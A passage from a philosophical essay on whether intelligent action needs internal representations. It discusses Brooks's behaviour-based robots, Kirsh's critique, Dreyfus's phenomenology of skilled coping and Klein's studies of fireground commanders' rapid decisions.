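In the 1991 paper, Brooks rejected a central model that the whole robot consults, explicit goals, and tokens that have a meaning of their own, such as Shakey's entry for a block. The paper's title suggests a broader claim, that Allen has no representations at all. A message inside Allen is only a number, and nobody can interpret it without looking at both the machine that sends it and the machine that receives it. Brooks anticipated the reply that such a robot has implicit representations, but he was unhappy with the word "representation" because Allen has no variables to fill in and no rules to select.

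However, Allen does have representations by the three tests introduced earlier. Its sonar readings carry information about the distance to nearby objects. The avoidance layer uses this information, since different readings would send the robot in a different direction. The readings can also be wrong, for instance when a smooth, slanted wall deflects the sound and seems much further away than it is. Brooks himself used the term "internal representation" in 1990 for Allen's treatment of each reading as a repulsive force.

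Ramsey could still dismiss the readings as links in a causal chain, because they lead almost directly to the motors and Allen replaces them a second later. The exploring layer's record of the robot's movements is harder to dismiss. Tracking one's position by adding up one's movements is called path integration, and desert ants do it too. Allen's running total carries information about where the robot is in relation to its goal, the layer steers by it, and it goes wrong if a wheel slips. It also stands in for the spot Allen is heading for, which the sonars may no longer pick out. This is a small internal model, and it seems to differ from an explicit goal only in being a couple of numbers in one part of the network.

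Brooks's point about interpreting messages doesn't count against this. Harding interprets the activations of a neural network in much the same way, and a number whose meaning comes only from how one machine produces it and another uses it still has a meaning.

By 1991 Brooks was stating his position more mildly. He rejected the criticism that he had advocated no representation whatsoever, and he accepted that a layer could contain a partial model suited to its task. He also approved of representations that describe things by their relation to the robot. His example is Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game in which bees chase a penguin. Pengi represented "the bee that is chasing me now" rather than a particular bee, such as bee number 27, so it made no difference if this was a different bee from two minutes before. Brooks still rejected a complete, central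 model made of symbols, which is a more plausible and less radical claim than the one in his title.

### Herbert, Toto and the Roomba

Brooks acknowledged that he did not know how many layers he could add before their interactions became unmanageable, how complex behaviour could become without a central representation, or whether a fixed network of simple machines could learn. In 1990 he added that it was unclear how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate, or how to combine several senses when a task required it. By 1991 a six-legged robot in his laboratory had learned in a minute or two to coordinate its legs, but none of his robots had learned a new behaviour. His group had tried and failed to produce new behaviours by simulated evolution. Dreyfus, who otherwise sympathised with Brooks, later complained that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings.

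Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built Herbert to find out how much a robot could do with almost no memory. It wandered around offices, took empty drink cans from people's desks and brought them back to where it had started. Connell allowed no part of the program to store anything for more than three seconds, and the modules that produced the robot's behaviours could not send each other messages.

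Herbert's behaviours coordinated through the world. A laser system that detected can-like shapes drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The laser system did not signal to the arm, whose own behaviours monitored the wheels and started when the wheels stopped turning. The arm then moved until a can broke an infrared beam between the fingers of the hand, and a reflex closed the fingers on whatever had broken the beam. As a result, a person could hand Herbert a can, and it would take the can and pull back its arm as usual.

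Herbert used a compass to get home, following rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". It had one set of rules for the way out and another for the way back, and the distance between its fingers determined which set applied. The position of the fingers therefore served as a memory that Herbert had found a can, though this memory could be wrong if the fingers had closed on something else. Connell had chosen the rules to suit the building, so they included some knowledge of its layout even though Herbert had no map.

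There is good evidence that Herbert could do the parts of its task, but rather little that it could do the whole. It found cans in dozens of trials and picked them up more than a hundred times. Brooks mentions only one occasion on which it completed the whole task, and he blames the hardware, since chips worked loose from their sockets about every fifteen minutes.

Toto, which Maja Matarić built in the same laboratory, did have a map. The robot's lower layers followed walls and avoided collisions, while another layer recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors. Each new landmark was assigned a free group of finite state machines, which linked itself to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark along the links, adding up the distance. When the signal reached the group for Toto's current position, it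 gave the direction of the shortest route. As Toto moved, the next group supplied the next direction.

Matarić first got this working with a simple network and then improved it by adding behaviours. One let Toto predict the next landmark, so it could recover after getting lost. Another used the compass to roughly estimate Toto's position, which helped to distinguish landmarks that looked alike.

Toto's map was an internal model in the full sense, because Toto could use it to plan a route to a place beyond the range of its sensors. Brooks emphasised that the map was not central, that nothing could manipulate it the way a program manipulates symbols, and that the machines that stored it also did the planning. These are real differences from Shakey, but they concern how a robot stores and uses a model, and Toto still needed one to find its way to a chosen place.

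The Roomba vacuum cleaner went through a similar change. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, began selling it in 2002. The early models had no map. They drove in spirals, followed walls and turned away when they bumped into something, and in time they covered most of a floor. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model with a camera that built a map as it cleaned.

A robot can clean a floor without a map, but it needs some record of where it has been to do so efficiently. By a rough calculation, a robot moving completely at random would clean only about 63% of a floor while driving over an area equal to the floor's, because it would cross some patches several times. It would need to drive about three times as far to clean 95%. A robot with a map can go up and down in rows and cover nearly everything in one pass. After recharging, it can also return to where it stopped. Later models could go to a room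 that the owner named, such as the kitchen, which requires some record of the home.

### Kirsh's reply

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh made a general argument along these lines before Toto existed. His paper *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) dates from 1987 but appeared alongside Brooks's. Kirsh agreed that a surprising amount of activity needs no thought, but he noted that Brooks's robots were "riddled with wires" whose messages vary with features of the world. If that is enough for representation, he wrote, Brooks accepts representations too. Kirsh thought the real dispute was about concepts. A creature with the concept of red can recognise that apples and paint can both be red, and can consider whether something else might be too. He took Brooks to be claiming that about 97% of human activity does not require this ability.

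Kirsh gave a good example in support of Brooks's side. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle can look for a corner of the right shape, try a piece and see whether it fits. A correct piece never spoils a later move, so she needn't plan ahead. Kirsh calls such activity situation-determined, because what she can see at the time is enough for her to decide what to do.

He then listed activities for which it isn't enough. People predict what others will do, prepare for events they can't yet perceive, follow recipes and advice, solve practical problems such as how much paper a parcel needs, and talk or play music in ways that their surroundings don't determine. Even making tea involves some of this. Pouring and stirring may need no thought, but someone has to count the guests, put out enough cups and arrange the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour.

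Perception and learning raise further difficulties. A robot retracing its steps after a wrong turn must recognise from behind what it has seen only from the front, so a stored snapshot isn't enough. And a robot that finds cola cans by detecting a red streak can't find coffee cups, although the two tasks are nearly the same. This last objection applies only partly to Herbert, because its laser detected a shape and its fingers closed on anything that came between them. But Connell had to find those shortcuts himself. Kirsh's deeper complaint was that a designer can use his own concepts to work out the right responses in advance, then build a machine in which those concepts are no longer visible.

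Brooks answered his critics in general, without naming Kirsh. When people told him his approach could never do some particular thing, he replied that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, and that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying although elephants don't play chess. His rivals worked on one problem at a time, and he asked for the same freedom. Some people suspected that he secretly expected to combine his robots with a conventional planning program and was exaggerating for effect. He denied this in 1991 and said his approach could eventually explain all of human intelligence, though he called this an empirical question and admitted that nobody yet knew whether the approach would scale up.

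Asking for time is reasonable, but it doesn't address the activities on Kirsh's list. The best answer from Brooks's laboratory was Toto, a robot that could head for a place it could not sense. Toto used a partial model, as Kirsh would have expected, but it had no concepts in his sense, because it could not apply what it had stored about one landmark to another. None of Brooks's robots could do the other activities on the list, such as taking advice or arranging a tray.

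### Brooks's present view

Brooks also used to insist that a machine needs a body, because only contact with the physical world can give its internal states any meaning. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected in *Intelligence without Robots* that a program could act in a real software environment, such as an operating system or a database, where experiments are cheaper and easier. Language models have since gone further than Etzioni proposed, because they learned to use language from text alone. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks concedes that this surprised him and most other researchers, but adds that the models still make things up.

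The essay is about companies such as Tesla and Figure, which hope to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by training networks on videos of people at work. Brooks calls the idea that such robots will soon replace manual workers "pure fantasy thinking", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the same view in *Fortune* the following February. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with makers of humanoids for investment.

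Part of his argument resembles the one he made about bananas and chairs. Brooks disputes enthusiasts' claim that networks learned to recognise speech and label pictures with no help from human ideas about the problem. He replies that engineers had first converted the raw signal into a suitable form. In speech recognition, they cut the sound into short frames and separate its frequencies, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and video captures none of what they detect.

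Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches, and she needs about four times as long. This is one person in one pair of videos, and she did still light the match. She had also learned the skill with normal fingertips, so the videos don't show what a robot that never had touch could learn.

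Most companies and laboratories train robots to learn a policy that responds only to what the sensors detect at that moment. Brooks's most surprising suggestion in the essay is that this may be the wrong target. He thinks people sometimes follow a plan when they handle things and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. He cites Johansson's finding that people judge what an object is made of, predict how much force they will need to lift it, and quickly correct themselves if they were wrong. Such a prediction passes all three tests for a representation. Kirsh gave much the same example in 1987, noting that nobody picks up a heavy textbook the way they pick up a paper cup.

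Brooks now thinks that a robot with skilled hands will have to learn how to plan. In 1987 he wanted to get rid of explicit goals, although his robots could always store some information between sensing and acting, and Toto made plans of a sort. But he has not adopted Shakey's approach. He offers the idea tentatively, and he suggests that the plan might take the form of a finite state machine, the component from which he built Allen.

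## Dreyfus on smooth coping

Hubert Dreyfus reached much the same conclusion as Brooks, but by describing what skilled action is like for the person doing it rather than by building robots. He taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s and later at Berkeley, and he relied heavily on the phenomenologists Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Phenomenology tries to describe experience accurately before explaining it.

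Smooth coping is skilled action that responds directly to a situation, without deliberation or a goal held in mind. Dreyfus usually called it "skillful" or "absorbed" coping. It includes returning a tennis serve as well as everyday acts such as driving to the office, brushing one's teeth and standing at a comfortable distance from others in a lift. Dreyfus thought philosophers had concentrated on deliberation and so had studied action mainly when it goes wrong. White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, compares this to trying to understand how a car engine works by studying only broken-down cars.

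Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation – Merleau-Ponty's critique of mental representation*, claims that learning and skilled action require neither mental representations nor brain representations. An accurate description of a tennis player's experience might establish the claim about mental representations, but the claim about brain representations needs further argument.

### From novice to expert

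Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divided the learning of a skill into five stages. Dreyfus describes adults who learn from an instructor, because the stages are easiest to see in them, and uses a driver and a chess player as examples.

As a novice, the driver learns rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour. The chess player learns a numerical value for each type of piece and a rule to exchange pieces whenever she would capture more value than she loses. Both act like a computer following a program, and both perform badly. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus points out that the car will stall if the driver changes up too early on a hill, and that an opponent can easily trap the chess player by sacrificing a valuable piece.

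Advanced beginners have seen enough examples to recognise things that nobody has defined for them. The driver changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing or straining, and he can tell a drunken driver from an impatient one. The chess player notices when her opponent's king's side is weak and follows the maxim to attack it. A novice couldn't use this maxim because he wouldn't recognise a weak king's side.

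The learners soon notice more than they can deal with. They become competent by choosing a plan, which determines what matters and what they can ignore. On a curved motorway exit, the driver considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in. He decides he is going too fast, then has to choose whether to ease off the accelerator, lift his foot altogether or brake. The chess player decides to attack the king and disregards the weaknesses this creates in her own position. Situations differ in too many ways for an instructor to list the right plan for each, so the learners have to take responsibility for their choices. The driver is shaken if he skids, and the chess player feels her mistakes in the pit of her stomach. Dreyfus thinks learners stagnate without this emotional involvement, because it lets success and failure directly strengthen or weaken their responses.

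A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain feels at once that he is going too fast, but still has to decide how to slow down. A proficient chess player sees immediately that she should attack and then calculates how.

Experts no longer make even that decision. The driver's foot comes off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount, and the chess player, now a grandmaster, sees the best move. Dreyfus argues that experts have learned to distinguish situations that look alike to a proficient performer but call for different actions. Each finer class of situation has its own response, so the expert has nothing left to work out. He cites an estimate that a master can distinguish about 50,000 types of chess position, and he guesses that driving requires a similar number.

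Anyone who has learned to drive will recognize the early stages. The last stage is more controversial. Many psychologists think experts keep deliberating, and Dreyfus supports his view mainly with typical cases and a few observations, such as how well strong chess players do in very fast games. He also allows that experts deliberate when they face something unfamiliar. But even if he is right about all five stages, they don't show that experts lack representations. A player who responds differently to 50,000 types of position must have something inside her that differs between types, affects which move she makes, and sometimes leads her to mistake one type for another.

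### The intentional arc and maximal grip

Dreyfus takes two ideas from Merleau-Ponty to explain how experts act without representations. The first is the intentional arc, a loop in which what people have learned changes how their surroundings look to them, which changes how they act and what they learn next. Someone who has lived in a city for years can walk home without consulting a record of past walks, because the right turning looks like the way to go.

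On the rival account, which Dreyfus attributes to the philosopher Edmund Husserl, people store experiences and recall them when they meet something similar. A woman looking at the front of a house would expect it to have a back because it reminds her of other houses. Merleau-Ponty objected that the front of a house resembles many things in many ways. To recall other houses, rather than other white things or other things with windows, she must already have recognised it as a house, but the memories were supposed to explain that recognition. Dreyfus concludes that experience has changed how she sees, so she doesn't need to add memories to what is in front of her.

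This is a good objection to the idea that people find their way by searching stored experiences. But the change that experience has made in the woman may still carry information about houses, as it seemed to for the viewers of Ames's skewed room.

Maximal grip is the tendency to move towards the best position for dealing with something. Visitors to a gallery step back from a large painting and lean towards a small one until they can see both the whole and the details, without having any particular distance in mind. Dreyfus's main example is a tennis swing. A beginner may try to keep her eye on the ball and her racket perpendicular to the court. An expert in the middle of a good game feels her arm go up and the racket move to the right angle, as if the situation were drawing it there. When her position is wrong, she feels a tension that eases as she gets closer to the best one. She couldn't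 say what the best position is, so Dreyfus concludes that she is not aiming at a representation of it and that her stroke can be "purposive without the agent entertaining a purpose".

Merleau-Ponty compared this to a soap bubble. The film starts out misshapen, and each part of it responds only to the forces acting on it. The film becomes a sphere, although no part of it contains a plan of one.

The bubble shows that a system can reach a definite end state without representing it beforehand. But a tennis player differs from a bubble in that thousands of earlier shots have shaped her swing, and she can be mistaken about the conditions. Balls bounce lower on grass than on clay, so a player used to clay may swing too high in her first match on grass because she is still attuned to the higher bounce.

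### Neural networks and the rabbit's brain

Dreyfus admitted that coping without a goal in mind could seem like magic. In the children's game of "hot" and "cold", one player searches for a hidden object while another tells him whether he is getting warmer. The searcher doesn't need to know where the object is, but the other player does. Dreyfus therefore needed a mechanism to guide a tennis player to the right position even though nothing in her represented that position.

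To explain learning, Dreyfus appealed to feed-forward neural networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. A training procedure called backpropagation adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to a wrong answer. Similar inputs then tend to produce similar outputs. The network keeps no separate record of each example, because all the examples alter the same weights. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote the psychologists David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, who wrote that information in such a system is better thought of as "evoked" than "found".

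In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus imagines a network that takes chess positions as inputs and outputs moves. If the network responds to a new position as it would to an old one, it has in effect treated the two as similar, without anyone having to specify in advance which similarities count. This avoids Merleau-Ponty's objection to Husserl.

Even without records of past games, such a network could represent the current position in its activations. Dreyfus suggested that activity in the middle layers might correspond to the expectations and perspective an expert brings to a situation. Strictly, this requires a network with loops, because a purely feed-forward one retains no activity from earlier inputs. An internal state that corresponds to an expectation, affects the output and may turn out to be wrong would pass all three tests for a representation.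 Researchers have since found many apparent examples in trained networks.

To explain action, Dreyfus turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits' brains respond to smells. According to Freeman, when a rabbit repeatedly encounters a smell that leads to food, some of the connections between its neurons grow stronger. Later, a faint whiff of the smell sets off a burst of activity across a whole region of the rabbit's brain, and this activity moves towards a pattern that the earlier encounters made stable.

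Dreyfus explains this by picturing a landscape. Each point stands for a possible pattern of brain activity, and its height stands for the energy needed to keep the brain in that pattern. The brain's activity moves like a ball rolling downhill. The bottom of a valley is an attractor, and all the slopes that lead down to it make up its basin of attraction. Learning shapes the landscape so that different smells lead to different valleys. A whiff leads to the right valley if it puts the ball anywhere in that valley's basin, even if it doesn't exactly match any earlier whiff.

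A simple landscape with one dimension shows how this works:

*E(x) = (x² − 1)²*

Here *x* is the state of the system and *E* is its energy. There are valleys at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, with a hill between them at 0. Suppose the system always moves downhill, at a speed equal to the steepness of the slope:

*dx/dt = −dE/dx = −4x(x² − 1)*

If an input puts the system at 0.3, the rate of change is about 1.1, so *x* increases toward the valley at 1. If the input puts it at −0.3, *x* decreases toward −1. At every moment, the system's movement depends only on the slope at its current position. Freeman's attractors are more complicated because they are chaotic, so the activity keeps fluctuating within a characteristic range instead of settling at one point.

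Dreyfus applied the same picture to tennis. Seeing the oncoming ball puts the player's sensory-motor system in a particular basin, and she makes the movements that take it downhill. She feels this descent as an easing of tension. The slope is enough to guide her, so her brain doesn't need to represent where the descent ends.

This answers the question about "hot" and "cold", but the application to tennis is speculative. Freeman modelled how animals learn to recognise things, and Dreyfus himself calls the tennis player a hypothetical case. He also restricts the account to basic skills for getting around in the world, performed in flow. He says that holding a conversation is also a kind of absorbed coping, but it doesn't seem to consist in reducing a tension.

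### From experience to the brain

Dreyfus concedes that an attractor could be called a representation "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action on that basis. This concession is more significant than he suggests. The attractor that the rabbit's brain activity settles into carries information about the smell and affects what the rabbit does next. If another smell happened to put the activity in the basin for food, the rabbit would look for food that wasn't there. The attractor therefore passes all three tests. Ramsey might still dismiss it as a link in a causal chain, and that may be the best defence of Dreyfus's position. Freeman's model supports a narrower claim, that a system can reach a goal without consulting an internal description of the goal on the way.

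One of Dreyfus's examples shows why experts' experience is poor evidence about their brains. Instructor pilots taught beginners a rule for the order in which to look at their instruments, and believed they followed it themselves. When Air Force psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flights, the order varied with the situation and apparently followed no rule. Dreyfus argues that the instructors could not have been aiming at a pattern of eye movements they knew nothing about. That is reasonable, but these experts were wrong even about where they were looking, and a tennis player who reports that she has no representation of her swing is in a much worse position to know.

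Dreyfus was rightly cautious when other people drew conclusions about the brain. In 2001 Ognjen Amidzic and colleagues reported that amateur chess players and grandmasters showed bursts of activity in different brain areas, and took this as a sign that grandmasters retrieve remembered patterns of pieces. Dreyfus replied that the results showed only that the two groups' brains worked differently. For the same reason, the results don't show that grandmasters do without remembered patterns.

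Webber (2002) argues in *Doing without representation* that Dreyfus has ruled out only conceptual representation. A representation is conceptual if its parts can be reused in other thoughts. Someone with the concept of a cat can believe that cats are tame and that they are smaller than houses, and can draw conclusions from these beliefs. A nonconceptual representation also specifies a possible state of affairs, but the person who has it can't draw conclusions from it or put it into words. A tennis player's brain could represent the right position for her racket in this way.

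Dreyfus argued that a player is not guided by a represented goal, because how a shot feels can differ from how it turns out. A shot can feel right even though a gust of wind carries the ball out, or clumsy even though the ball goes in. The feeling also comes in degrees, while the ball either goes in or doesn't. Webber replies that the player's brain may represent both the result she wants and an ideal movement, which her actual movement can match more or less closely.

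Dreyfus also relied on Merleau-Ponty's discussion of Schneider, a brain-damaged former soldier who could take hold of his nose when asked but could not point to it. Dreyfus argued that if Schneider had been using a representation of where his nose was, he could have used it to point as well. Webber answers that this would follow only if the representation were conceptual, since a nonconceptual one might be available only for grasping.

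Webber is right that Dreyfus has not excluded nonconceptual representations. Webber does not claim to have shown that they exist, which would require evidence from inside brains or networks. In his papers, Dreyfus does not answer the objection beyond conceding that attractors are representations in a very weak sense. Since attractors are the sort of states Webber has in mind, the two may disagree more about the word "representation" than about brains.

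### Intention and concepts in unreflective action

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, thought that every action involves an "intention in action". As Dreyfus explains Searle's view, an action has conditions of satisfaction, which specify what would count as success. The person must have these in mind as a goal, or at least as a goal she could become conscious of, and must experience her intention as causing her body to move. Searle asks us to compare someone who raises her arm with someone whose arm goes up because of an electrode in her brain. He argues that only an intention in action can explain why the two movements feel different.

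Dreyfus agrees that actions can succeed or fail, but he thinks Searle has overlooked actions that feel, in a way, passive. The tennis player feels the situation drawing the stroke out of her. Unlike the person with the electrode, however, she could stop if she wanted to, and this is enough to make the stroke something she does. Dreyfus accepts Searle's description of deliberate action, such as a beginner's effort to hold her racket straight, but he thinks people act deliberately only when they are learning or when something has interrupted their coping.

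This reply is convincing about what acting feels like, since people often act without noticing any intention, but it is less convincing about goals. An expert player can't describe the final angle of her racket, but if asked what she was doing, she could say she was trying to return the ball. She therefore has a goal she could become conscious of, which is all Searle requires of a goal. Dreyfus comes close to accepting this when he says that actions aim at what we would want if we thought about it.

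The philosopher John McDowell objected to the claim that coping is free of concepts. He agreed that experts often act without reflection, but argued that they can still be using concepts when they do. On this view, a driver who brakes for a child doesn't have to think "that is a child" as a separate step, because his understanding of what children are is part of how he sees the road. White reports that McDowell, Searle and other critics thought Dreyfus's notion of a concept was too detached and intellectual, which led him to treat everything unreflective as nonconceptual.

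Dreyfus replied that people, unlike other animals, can step back from what they are doing and think about it in concepts. But he denied that these concepts were present before people stepped back. He thought that stepping back transforms the experience, and that the reasons someone then gives for an action were not implicit in the action itself.

White describes the philosopher Joseph Rouse's distinction between descriptive and normative accounts of concepts. On a descriptive account, a performance is conceptual if concepts are actually present in it. On a normative account, it is conceptual if it is appropriate to judge it by standards of reason. For example, other players can criticise a grandmaster's instant move as a blunder, regardless of what, if anything, she was thinking. Rouse thinks Dreyfus's arguments may count against the descriptive account but don't affect the normative one.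 If McDowell's claim is normative, he and Dreyfus could both be right, and their dispute would have no bearing on what the grandmaster's brain contains.

### The relevance problem

Dreyfus also had an argument against symbolic AI that does not depend on what coping feels like. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, thought a program could acquire common sense from a few million facts about objects and their uses. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, says the real difficulty was knowing which of those facts were relevant in a given situation. One version of this is the frame problem. If someone carries a birthday cake into another room, a program that stores a description of the house has to work out that the candles have moved too, but that the colour of the icing and the position of the sofa have not changed.

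Minsky proposed grouping the facts into "frames", each of which describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and lists what normally matters in it. But the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. For that it would need another frame listing the facts relevant to recognising parties, and so on without end. In the 1960s and early 1970s, programmers avoided the problem by restricting their programs to "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which they had decided in advance what could be relevant.

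Like Ryle's regress, this is a serious problem for systems that select facts by consulting further rules. It does not arise for a system in which relevant things simply have more effect than irrelevant ones, whether or not the system contains representations. Dreyfus thought people worked this way, because past experience makes what matters stand out to them.

Brooks's robots didn't have to keep a description of the world up to date, and Dreyfus called this an important advance. But he argued that they avoided the relevance problem without solving it, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. One of the robots, Allen, moved away from anything close to it, whether it was a waste bin or somebody trying to hand it something. Brooks had decided in advance what Allen's sensors could detect and how it would respond, and nothing that happened to the robot could change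 this. Dreyfus made the same complaint about Pengi, the program that played a penguin game. Its designers had tried to follow Heidegger, but they had also fixed what could be relevant, and the program did not learn.

Dreyfus was harsher about Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks began building in the 1990s with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They hoped it would learn to speak and to coordinate its hands and eyes. Dreyfus said it achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that the project had too few graduate students and that progress had been real but slow. Dreyfus thought the mistake was to assume that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added. His brother had compared this way of thinking to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

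Dreyfus criticized Brooks for removing the central model without replacing it with anything that could learn what matters. This is a fair criticism of the robots Allen and Herbert, but it is about learning rather than representation.

Dreyfus doubted that neural networks would learn to pick out the features that people notice. Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so a network might generalise from its examples in a way that no human would. He thought people generalise in similar ways because they have similar brains, because their bodies lead them to meet the same things early and often (such as objects within reach), and because the same things satisfy them. He accepted that a being without a body could master chess, but he expected networks without bodies to seem "hopelessly stupid" to us in most of life.

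Language models are mixed evidence for Dreyfus's view. They can usually identify which facts matter at a birthday party, and they learned to do this from examples rather than from Minsky's frames. But they learned it without a body like ours, which Dreyfus had thought very unlikely.

In *Ground-Level Intelligence*, Cappuccio and Wheeler question whether Dreyfus solved the relevance problem even for people. They distinguish responding to what matters within a situation from switching appropriately between situations. A tennis player's trained responses might explain how she plays a rally but not how she reacts when a spectator collapses. Erik Rietveld, who defends a view close to Dreyfus's, replies that the two abilities can't be separated. Patients with a disorder called utilization behaviour respond to whatever is in front of them, and may start making a bed in someone else's house. Rietveld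 thinks healthy people don't do this because everything else they know about their situation affects even their simplest responses.

Cappuccio and Wheeler's own example is harder for Dreyfus to explain. Before his radio broadcast at the start of the Second World War, King George VI repeated tongue twisters to control his stammer. He was preparing for a speech he had not yet begun, so he was not just responding to his current situation. Cappuccio and Wheeler argue that Dreyfus's account can't accommodate such preparation, partly because it rejects representations.

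## Klein on rapid decisions by experts

Dreyfus relied mostly on typical cases to support his picture of the expert, who acts without deliberating. The psychologist Gary Klein arrived at a similar picture by asking experts about particular decisions. In 1985, under a US Army contract, he and two colleagues studied fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's own company, ShadowBox Training, the first fire chief he met warned him that the interview would be short because he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down.

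### The fireground study

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) report interviews with 26 officers who had an average of 23 years of experience and a minimum of 12. They asked the officers to describe incidents that had been a challenge to command or were out of the ordinary. The 32 incidents collected were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Nineteen had happened within the past year, but eleven were more than three years old.

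Interviews took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then worked out a timeline with him and went through the decision points, which they defined as moments when he could have done something else. They asked what he had noticed, what he was trying to achieve and which other options he had considered. Officers often couldn't think of any alternative. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested one themselves.

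The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. At 127 of them (81%), the officer recognised the situation as typical and did what was typical for it. He compared two or more options at only 18 (just under 12%), and at the other 11 he had to invent something. The officers estimated that they made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute. When they compared options, they usually relied on a single consideration. For example, one officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could use what remained of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

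In a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, however, the officers recognised what to do at only 10 of the 22 decision points. None of them had seen anything like it. They argued over what to do for two days, took a third day off to plan, and eventually called in consultants who had fought such fires and saw at once what was needed. One officer said that "our heads were like stone". The same sort of people deliberated when they lacked the relevant experience, which supports Klein's view that experience makes deliberation unnecessary. The fire supplied only 12 of the 29 decisions that did not rest on recognition, contrary to ShadowBox Training's claim that it explains most of them.

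### How far to trust the interviews

The officers described their thinking from memory, sometimes years later. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. Klein and colleagues knew this argument and presented their results as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for a model. They did not formally check whether two people would code the same interview the same way. They also give the number of comparisons as 16 in their discussion but show 18 in their tables.

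On the other hand, Klein's team did not find what they expected. They thought commanders would compare just two options, which they considered a radical idea, and would reason by analogy with particular earlier fires. They found only three decisions based on such analogies, which they counted among the 127. The interviewers also asked about deliberation first, and turned to other explanations only if the officer reported none. Leading questions are therefore unlikely to explain why so many officers denied having compared anything.

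These denials are fairly good evidence that the commanders didn't consciously compare options, especially when they had less than a minute, but poor evidence about what happened in their brains. A brain might weigh several responses at once and make only the winner conscious, and to the commander this would feel like having only one option. Klein considered this possibility in his chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993) and replied that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so the burden of proof lies with those who believe in the hidden comparison. That is a reasonable reply for someone who wants to describe how commanders think. But anyone who claims that no comparison takes place at any level also needs evidence, which interviews can't provide.

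The 81% figure also includes trivial decisions, as Klein explained in the same chapter. When his group looked only at harder decisions, experienced fireground commanders relied on recognition for 58% and novices for 46%. The figure was 51% for people managing forest fires, 60% for design engineers and 42% for tank platoon leaders. The coders in these studies were strict, counting a decision as analytical at any sign that someone had contrasted two options. Even so, recognition seems to account for about half of difficult decisions rather than four-fifths. The gap between experts and novices could easily be chance, because it rests on 48 decisions by experts and 33 by novices.

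### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein explains the commanders' speed with the recognition-primed decision model. An expert recognises what kind of situation he is in and takes the first workable action that comes to mind, after checking it in his imagination if he has time. When he recognises the situation, he also knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic, and what people typically do in such a case.

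The model has three variants, which one of the fires in the study can illustrate. In the simplest, the commander recognises the situation and acts. Someone had reported a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke as he walked past the front. In the basement he found flames climbing a laundry chute, and he recognised a vertical fire that had only just started. The cue to watch was how far up the chute it had spread. He expected his crews to get above it in time, and his goal was to put it out before it spread further. The usual way to do this is to attack from above, so he sent crews upstairs with hoses.

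If the commander had been less sure, he might have imagined carrying out the order before he gave it, picturing the crews climbing the stairs, opening the chute and finding the flames still below them. If he had foreseen a problem, he would have adjusted the plan or, if that failed, moved on to the next most typical action. Klein calls this mental simulation, but he does not mention the commander doing it at this stage.

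The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. This contradicted the commander's expectations, so he had to reassess the situation, which is the most complex variant. He went back to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the eaves. He imagined how the fire must have reached the top floor and pushed smoke along the corridor, and concluded that the whole building was in danger. This changed everything that had followed from his earlier recognition. His goal was now to get people out, and he expected that the fire might spread too fast for everyone to escape. The front stairs, which he had hardly thought about before, became the main way out. He stopped fighting the fire, called for reinforcements and ordered a search.

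The commander never asked whether an action was the best one available. Klein compares this to Herbert Simon's satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. Simon had not explained how people find a good option without generating many. Klein answers that experience usually supplies one straight away. The commander also always has an action ready in case he runs out of time, unlike someone who is still comparing options.

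Expectations can affect a decision even when the expert doesn't know what they are. In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the heart of the fire, but it had little effect. He noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he suddenly ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together. This is plausible, but the officer didn't report it himself.

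### Mental simulation and internal models

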